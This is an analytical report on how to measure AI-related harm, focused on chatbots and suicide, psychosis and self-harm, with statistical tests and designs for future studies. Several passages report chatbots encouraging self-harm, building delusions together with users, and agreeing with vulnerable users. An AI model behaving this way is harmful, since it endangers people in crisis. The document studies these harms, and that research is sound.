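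Better reporting channels would still miss several kinds of harm. Someone who follows bad tax advice from a chatbot may not discover the mistake for years, and a job applicant may never learn that AI rejected her. Crime victims often can't tell that the criminal used AI. If a thief clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send money, she may know only that the caller sounded like her son. Failed attacks are even less likely to enter the records. For harms that have become very common, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead of individual reports.

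Regulators also usually lack exposure data. AI companies know how many conversations their systems have, and they may know users' ages and which version each person used. On August 29, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, and some of the requests concerned how companies monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office could use the same power to request usage figures if it can show that it needs them to check compliance.

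### Finding groups that report more than their share

Reports can reveal something about who is at risk even if nobody knows the overall rate of harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 25% of the reports about it, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

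The analyst chooses a factor β, such as 1.5, and flags any group whose over-representation is convincingly above it. The test runs after every new report, so it needs a stricter threshold than a single test, as sequential monitoring of vaccines does. In one version, the analyst flags a group after t reports if the number from that group reaches

tβm + √(βm(1 − βm)) × √(2.07 × t × ln(n(2 + log₂ t)²/α))

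Here m is the group's share of users, n is the number of groups and α is the accepted chance of ever flagging a group by mistake. The part before the plus sign is the number of reports expected if the group were over-represented by exactly β. The rest is a margin that allows for chance, repeated testing and the number of groups.

Suppose that m is 10%, β is 1.5, α is 5%, there are 10 groups, and a quarter of the reports come from teenagers. These numbers are invented.

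| Reports so far | From teenagers | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 30.9 | Keep collecting |
| 300 | 75 | 73.1 | Flag teenagers |

A flag shows that teenagers report more than their share, but not that they suffer more harm. They might simply complain more readily. To get from reports to risk, the analyst has to assume a limit on this difference. Let b be the largest plausible ratio between the group's reports per harmful event and the average for all users. The group's risk, relative to the average user's, is then at least

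β/b

If b is 1.25, a flag at β = 1.5 means that teenagers have at least 1.2 times the average risk. If b could be 2, that minimum falls to 0.75, and teenagers may be safer than other users. Researchers can't estimate b from reports alone, so they would have to measure it separately, for example by asking a random sample of users what went wrong and whether they reported it.

Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the share of the group that suffers harm:

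(β − f)/(h − f)

Here h is how often harmed members of the group report, and f is how often unharmed members do, both relative to the average user. The paper's example uses β = 1.5, f = 1 and h = 2, which gives a minimum of 50%. But for most products harm is rare, so people who suffer it will report far more often than the average user. If h is 200, the minimum drops to 0.25%. The formula is correct, but its answer depends almost entirely on h and f, which nobody can get from the reports.

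To try the test on real data, the researchers went through VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex and set β at 2 and α at 10%. Three versions of the test flagged two groups of young males on these dates in 2021:

| Version | Males 18–29 | Males 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | February 22, after 34 reports | May 10, after 256 reports |
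| Based on a betting strategy | March 23, after 61 reports | May 8, after 241 reports |
| Strictest | March 28, after 69 reports | May 30, after 530 reports |

The FDA added its warning about myocarditis in June, so the test might have drawn attention to young men two to four months sooner. But the researchers knew in advance which illness to look for. They also had no vaccination figures by age and sex together, so they estimated them by multiplying each age group's share by each sex's share. And young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they could have been over-represented after a harmless one. The test would need to adjust for background rates to rule this out.

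It also can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. If a chatbot update doubled the risk for all users, each group's share of the reports would stay the same, and nothing would be flagged. An analyst would have to look at the total number of reports, which brings back the problems of exposure and publicity.

For general-purpose AI, the test's hardest requirement may be knowing each group's share of users, because many people use chatbots without giving their true age. The basic test also assumes that reports are independent. That assumption fails if an online forum urges its members to complain, because the kind of people who use the forum would then look like a group at risk. OpenAI or Google could run the test on the complaints they receive, using the user data they have, but an outside organisation would first have to persuade them to share it.

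## Can anyone yet say how often chatbots cause serious psychological harm or suicide?

Nobody can yet say how often this happens. The published figures include more than a million distressed ChatGPT users a week, millions of unsafe replies a year and a few dozen psychiatric patients, but they measure different things:

| Quantity | What it counts | Where figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Users in distress | People who show signs of a crisis while using a chatbot | Companies' analyses of conversations, surveys |
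| Unsafe replies | Answers that encourage harm or fail to discourage it | Tests, chat logs |
| Harm after use | People who fell ill, injured themselves or died after using a chatbot | Lawsuits, news stories, psychiatric records |
| Harm caused by use | The part of that harm that wouldn't have happened without the chatbot | No reliable figures yet |

Only the fourth quantity is an attributable risk, and no fixed factor converts the others into it. For example, one person may tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, receive a good answer and recover, while another may receive a terrible answer and ignore it.

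### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the most quoted figures. The company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users are in both groups. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. If the percentages still applied then, about 1.3 million people a week were in the first group and about 600,000 were in the second.

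OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers considerably, because these conversations are rare and the software that detects them makes mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide. The software detects 800 of them, but it also flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. In total it flags 1,500 users, or 0.15%, but nearly half are false alarms and it misses 200 people in danger. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the real ones.

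A weekly share can't be turned into a yearly one either. The share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were in crisis every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

Other companies have published less. Mengesha and colleagues note that as of May 2026 there was no comparable figure for Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

Surveys show how many people use chatbots for their mental health, whether or not they are in crisis. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates from roughly 25% to 50%, some of which cover only people who already use chatbots. It found hardly any estimates for patients. According to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026), 34% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for this purpose at least once, and 3.6% did so daily. Those who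 had used one this way were more likely to have clinically significant depression or anxiety, but we would expect this even if chatbots had no effect on mood, because people look for help when they feel bad.

### Unsafe replies

Most studies of unsafe replies use simulated users. Transluce, a nonprofit, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and reported that the models were getting better at identifying suicide risk, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulated users more realistic by searching their own users' chats and sending Transluce anonymised patterns.

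Tests like this can show that one model is safer than another. But the share of unsafe replies in a test depends on how difficult the testers make the conversations, so it doesn't measure the share that real users receive. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, point out that nobody knows how closely the usual test sets resemble real use. Their criticism is sound, although most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, a mental health AI company, and so have a commercial interest in how people test such products.

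Real chat logs avoid this problem, but the people who hand them over are unusual. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users and chatbots had built up delusions together, and found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The unsafe share is therefore about 44% if it includes every case where the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor suggested help, and about 10% if it includes only cases where the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

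The 10% is about seven of 69 messages. Even if all 69 were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%, and several of the messages may come from the same person. Stanford (2026) has since tested how newer models would respond using 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm. This should be more realistic than testing with simulated users. However, because all 18 people reported harm, the failure rate can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

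People at higher risk may also receive more unsafe replies. In a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, those who reported suicidal thoughts in the past year also reported more chatbot behaviour that facilitated harm (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026). This may be partly because they have more conversations in which a reply could be dangerous.

### An estimate of unsafe replies in the United States

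Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many unsafe conversations US users have with chatbots each year, meaning conversations in which a user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so they estimated it from other figures.

First, they estimated the number of people in the US who use any chatbot in a given week. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, about 18% of its users are American, and it received roughly 75% of the web traffic to such services:

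140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 34 million

The same method gives about 243 million people for December 2025. The estimate then assumes that 0.15% of these people have a relevant conversation each week, or about 50,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. It multiplies these numbers by the share of replies that are unsafe, which it takes from OpenAI's test results to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

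The totals in the following table are reconstructed by assuming that user numbers grew steadily between the published figures and that ChatGPT's share of traffic was 75% in January 2025.

| Period | Average US weekly users | Conversations about suicide or self-harm | Unsafe share | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 119 million | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
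| August–September 2025 | 189 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 228 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 158 million | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

These totals match the published ones of about 4 and 12 million conversations, of which 2.4 and 4 million were unsafe. Unsafe conversations increased by a factor of 1.7 while all relevant conversations tripled, so the unsafe share fell to 1.7/3, or a little over half, of its earlier level. The paper prints this ratio inverted, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but its conclusion that the share fell is correct.

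On the same assumptions, the estimated number of unsafe conversations fell from about 645,000 in July 2025 to 126,000 in December, a drop that the yearly totals don't show. The December figure was slightly lower than the one for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise followed by a fall within one period.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

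The weakest assumption is the unsafe share. OpenAI chose test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For ordinary conversations, it gives only a relative change: unsafe replies about suicide and self-harm fell by an estimated 65% after the updates of autumn 2025. If the chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests (an invented figure), the totals would be about 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

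The trend would stay the same in that case, because dividing both years' figures by ten doesn't change their ratio. But OpenAI's own tests gave different estimates of the improvement. Going from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but when clinicians compared replies from the updated GPT-5 with those from the older GPT-4o, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases.

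Another doubtful assumption is that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the estimate increasingly describes products for which there were no data. Character platforms, on which users talk to fictional personas, are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The following table shows what happens to the 2025 estimate under less favourable assumptions from August on:

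| Assumption from August 2025 | Unsafe conversations in 2025 | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.1 million | 33% |
| ChatGPT and all others improved by only 52% | 5.2 million | 42% |
| ChatGPT improved as published; others, with 40% of use, did not improve | 5.4 million | 44% |
| ChatGPT improved by 52%; others did not improve | 6.1 million | 49% |

The unsafe share falls in every row, so the downward trend doesn't depend on taking OpenAI's largest improvement at face value. It does depend on the 60% figure for 2024, and there are no test results for models before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Mengesha and colleagues are also cautious. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, their model gave a 59% weight to the conclusion that risk per conversation fell while use grew, 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to both rising.

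The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It would leave out many people who seek support for self-harm or passing suicidal thoughts, so the estimated number of relevant conversations may be too low. And OpenAI measured it in 2025, when people may have confided in chatbots more readily than in early 2024.

By comparison, the incident databases contain at most six individual cases in either year. Dividing six cases by 4 million unsafe conversations would not give the risk an unsafe reply poses, because the databases miss most cases and some of the people in them might have harmed themselves anyway.

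### Lawsuits and doctors' accounts of harm

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a suicide. Mengesha and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to users' mental health problems. Many of the publicised deaths were of teenagers, some of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle such lawsuits in January 2026, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

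Lawsuits can provide a transcript, which most passive reports lack. The transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to die, but not how many other users received similar replies and survived, or what that person would have done without the chatbot. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of the number of cases, because a family first has to find the conversations, which may be on a locked phone.

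Doctors have also described cases. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in one year, and that chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime in two of them. That is about 7% of the people sent to one psychiatrist, so it doesn't give the rate among chatbot users or even among violent offenders.

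Individual case histories often contain several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis was due mainly to drugs and was made worse by several factors, including the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they do.

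### What psychiatric records show

Two hospital systems have searched their records for patients harmed by chatbots. In the Central Denmark Region, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues used the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. PsyPost reports that they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, which they got from ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, including 11 with delusions. Others had suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania.

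In the US, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28 patients as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports that the search began with 187 record entries about 73 patients, so the other 17 had used AI without apparent harm.

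| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | About 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients whose notes mention chatbots or AI | 126 | 73 |
| Patients with possible harm of any kind studied | 38 | 28 |
| Per 100,000 patients | 70 | 13 |
| Patients with delusions or psychosis | 11 | 28 |
| Per 100,000 patients | 20 | 13 |

The Danish rate is five times as high as the American one mostly because the Danish study counted more kinds of harm. For delusions and psychosis alone, the Danish rate is 20 per 100,000 and the American rate is 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

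Neither figure measures the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominators include patients who never used one, and the records are a poor guide to who did. If only a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 people, yet only 126 patients' notes mention one. Doctors rarely ask about chatbots, and they are more likely to write about one when a patient's use of it seems to have been harmful. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the 38 cases were "the tip of the iceberg". He also said that part of the increase over time was probably due to greater awareness among staff. He proposed in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, and he considers the results support for that hypothesis. The researchers do not claim that the study shows a direct causal link.

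The OECD's incident monitor omits that caution. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists the whole study as one incident and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries will therefore count the study's 38 uncertain cases as one established case.

In the Vanderbilt study, the chatbot amplified symptoms the patient already had in 18 of the 28 cases and was the object of the delusion in six. It seems to have triggered new symptoms in only three patients, or about 1.4 per 100,000. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, and it is hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered a first episode or merely amplified it, because early symptoms often go unnoticed. The researchers also used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

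Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and there were about 4.5 times as many cases per month after the release as before. The researchers link this to that model's tendency to agree with users. However, the number of weekly ChatGPT users grew sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so growing use could explain the increase without any change in the risk per user. In addition, the Vanderbilt team started looking because clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, and studies that begin with a cluster often overestimate the usual rate.

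Some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis is inevitable. Depression Center, a University of Michigan website, cites survey data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 seek mental health advice from AI. Psychosis also most often begins at these ages. If 50 of every 100,000 people this age had a first episode each year (an invented rate), then 500 of every million chatbot users this age would become psychotic in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would probably discuss their strange new experiences with the chatbot first.

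### How many chatbot users would die by suicide anyway?

The same problem is much larger for suicide. The World Health Organization estimated about 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. Suppose that chatbots have 1.2 billion regular users who resemble the world population. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, the number of users who died by suicide each year would be

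1.2 billion × 9/100,000 = 108,000

That is about 2,000 a week, and nearly all of them would have used a chatbot shortly before they died. This assumes that users resemble the world population, which is only roughly true, because few users are small children or very old, and some countries with many users have above-average suicide rates. At a suicide rate of 6 per 100,000, the total would be 72,000 a year, and at 14 it would be 168,000.

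A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show whether users die by suicide more often than they otherwise would. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would cause 5,400 extra deaths a year among these users, and only a small share of the families might ever suspect that a chatbot contributed.

The table shows how much data it would take to detect an increase by comparing users with similar non-users. It uses the formula given earlier for two groups of equal size, with an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

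| Increase in suicide risk | Suicides needed per group | Person-years needed per group | Extra deaths a year among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,600 | 73 million | 5,400 |
| 20% | 470 | 5.2 million | 21,600 |
| 50% | 95 | 1.1 million | 54,000 |
| 100% | 33 | 360,000 | 108,000 |

Denmark has excellent health registers, but with 6 million inhabitants it would need about 24 years to supply both groups for the first row, and chatbots would be very different by then. A doubling of the risk would be much easier to detect, so a study of a few million people could at least rule out increases that large within about a year.

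Researchers could also study people at higher risk. If 200 of every 100,000 psychiatric patients died by suicide each year (an invented rate), detecting a 5% increase would take about 3.3 million person-years per group instead of 73 million. But confounding could easily produce an apparent effect this small.

### Chatbots might also prevent suicides

Some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* turned to AI mostly because they feared the consequences of confiding in another person, and less because they couldn't get care. If a chatbot persuades someone like this to call a crisis line or talk to a friend, it may save a life. In the survey of young Americans that PhillyVoice describes, people who had used chatbots for their mental health were more likely to reach out to friends or family, though no more likely to see a professional.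 This is only an association, and people who talk about their problems may do so with everyone, including chatbots.

The direct evidence of benefit is also thin, and none of it measures deaths. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites studies in which Woebot and Wysa, chatbots built for mental health, may have reduced depression and anxiety, but those results may not apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users of general chatbots mostly say they are helpful and report few bad experiences. However, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cautions that feeling helped doesn't show that a person's condition improved.

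The net effect of chatbots on suicides is therefore different from the number of suicides they cause. If chatbots contributed to 200 suicides in a country in one year and prevented 300, a perfect comparison of users with non-users would find 100 fewer deaths among users. That result would be correct but would not show the 200 deaths that better replies might have prevented. A government deciding whether to ban chatbots needs the net figure, but a company deciding whether to fix its model, or a court considering one death, needs to know about the harm separately.

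### Studies that could give a rate

The most direct approach is to link records of chatbot use to health records. Researchers could then follow a large group of users and compare suicides and hospital admissions for self-harm between people with different amounts or kinds of use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a small study in which UCSF and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The study could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first, which ordinary notes rarely do. But it will include only patients, so it can't provide a rate for users in general.

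Even a complete link would leave serious confounding. People may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are in crisis, and the crisis also raises their risk of suicide. Comparing the same person at different times doesn't remove this confounding, because use rises and falls with the crisis. This self-controlled method also fails for suicide because death ends the observation.

A case-control study could reduce this problem by including only people who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The cases would be those who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. The controls would be people of the same age and sex who did neither. Clinicians would read the chat histories without knowing which group each person belonged to, and judge whether the chatbot had given an unsafe reply. With invented numbers, the result might be:

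| | Unsafe reply | Only safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | 60 | 140 |
| 800 controls | 160 | 640 |

The odds ratio is

(60/140) ÷ (160/640) ≈ 1.7

with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 2.4. If the ratio reflected cause and effect, unsafe replies would account for about 25 of the 60 cases that followed one. To get a rate, researchers would also need to know how many users the cases came from. And the ratio could still mislead, because chatbots' safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, and the most desperate people may have the longest ones.

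Random assignment would solve this. Assigning people in crisis to a more dangerous chatbot would be unethical, but companies regularly introduce new safeguards and could do so in stages. In September 2025 OpenAI announced 120 days of changes, including stronger protections for teenagers, trusted contacts, and moving some sensitive conversations to a model that followed safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). If a company chose at random which users received such a change first, the others would form a fair comparison group until they received it too.

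As an invented example, suppose that 2 million users have shown signs of suicidal planning, and half of them receive a new safeguard three months before the rest. If their suicide rate is 300 per 100,000 a year, about 750 people in the later group would die by suicide during those three months. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in deaths of about 14%. Such a reduction would directly estimate the deaths that the older version failed to prevent or helped to cause, though the study couldn't separate the two. Hospital admissions for self-harm are more common than suicides, so a study that counted them could detect a smaller percentage reduction.

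Delaying a safeguard that probably works is hard to defend if it could reach everyone today, but easier if nobody knows whether it helps or if the company would introduce it gradually anyway. Without random assignment, researchers could compare suicides before and after the safeguard was introduced, but OpenAI changed its model, its crisis-line referrals and its routing of conversations within a few months. A fall in suicides could be due to any of these changes, to people moving to another chatbot, or to something unrelated.

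All three designs require private information about people in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which protect users but can't be matched to death certificates. Asking for consent also protects people, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who have died can't be asked. Their families may not have access to their accounts, and some users give a false name or none.

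As a compromise, the company could keep the conversations to itself and send a health agency a coded list of users, showing how much each person used the chatbot, which model version they used and whether software had flagged an unsafe reply. The agency would add hospital admissions and deaths, remove anything that identified a person, and let researchers analyse the result on its own computers. The researchers would have to rely on the company's software to identify unsafe replies. To check it, they could ask a sample of users to let independent clinicians read their chats.
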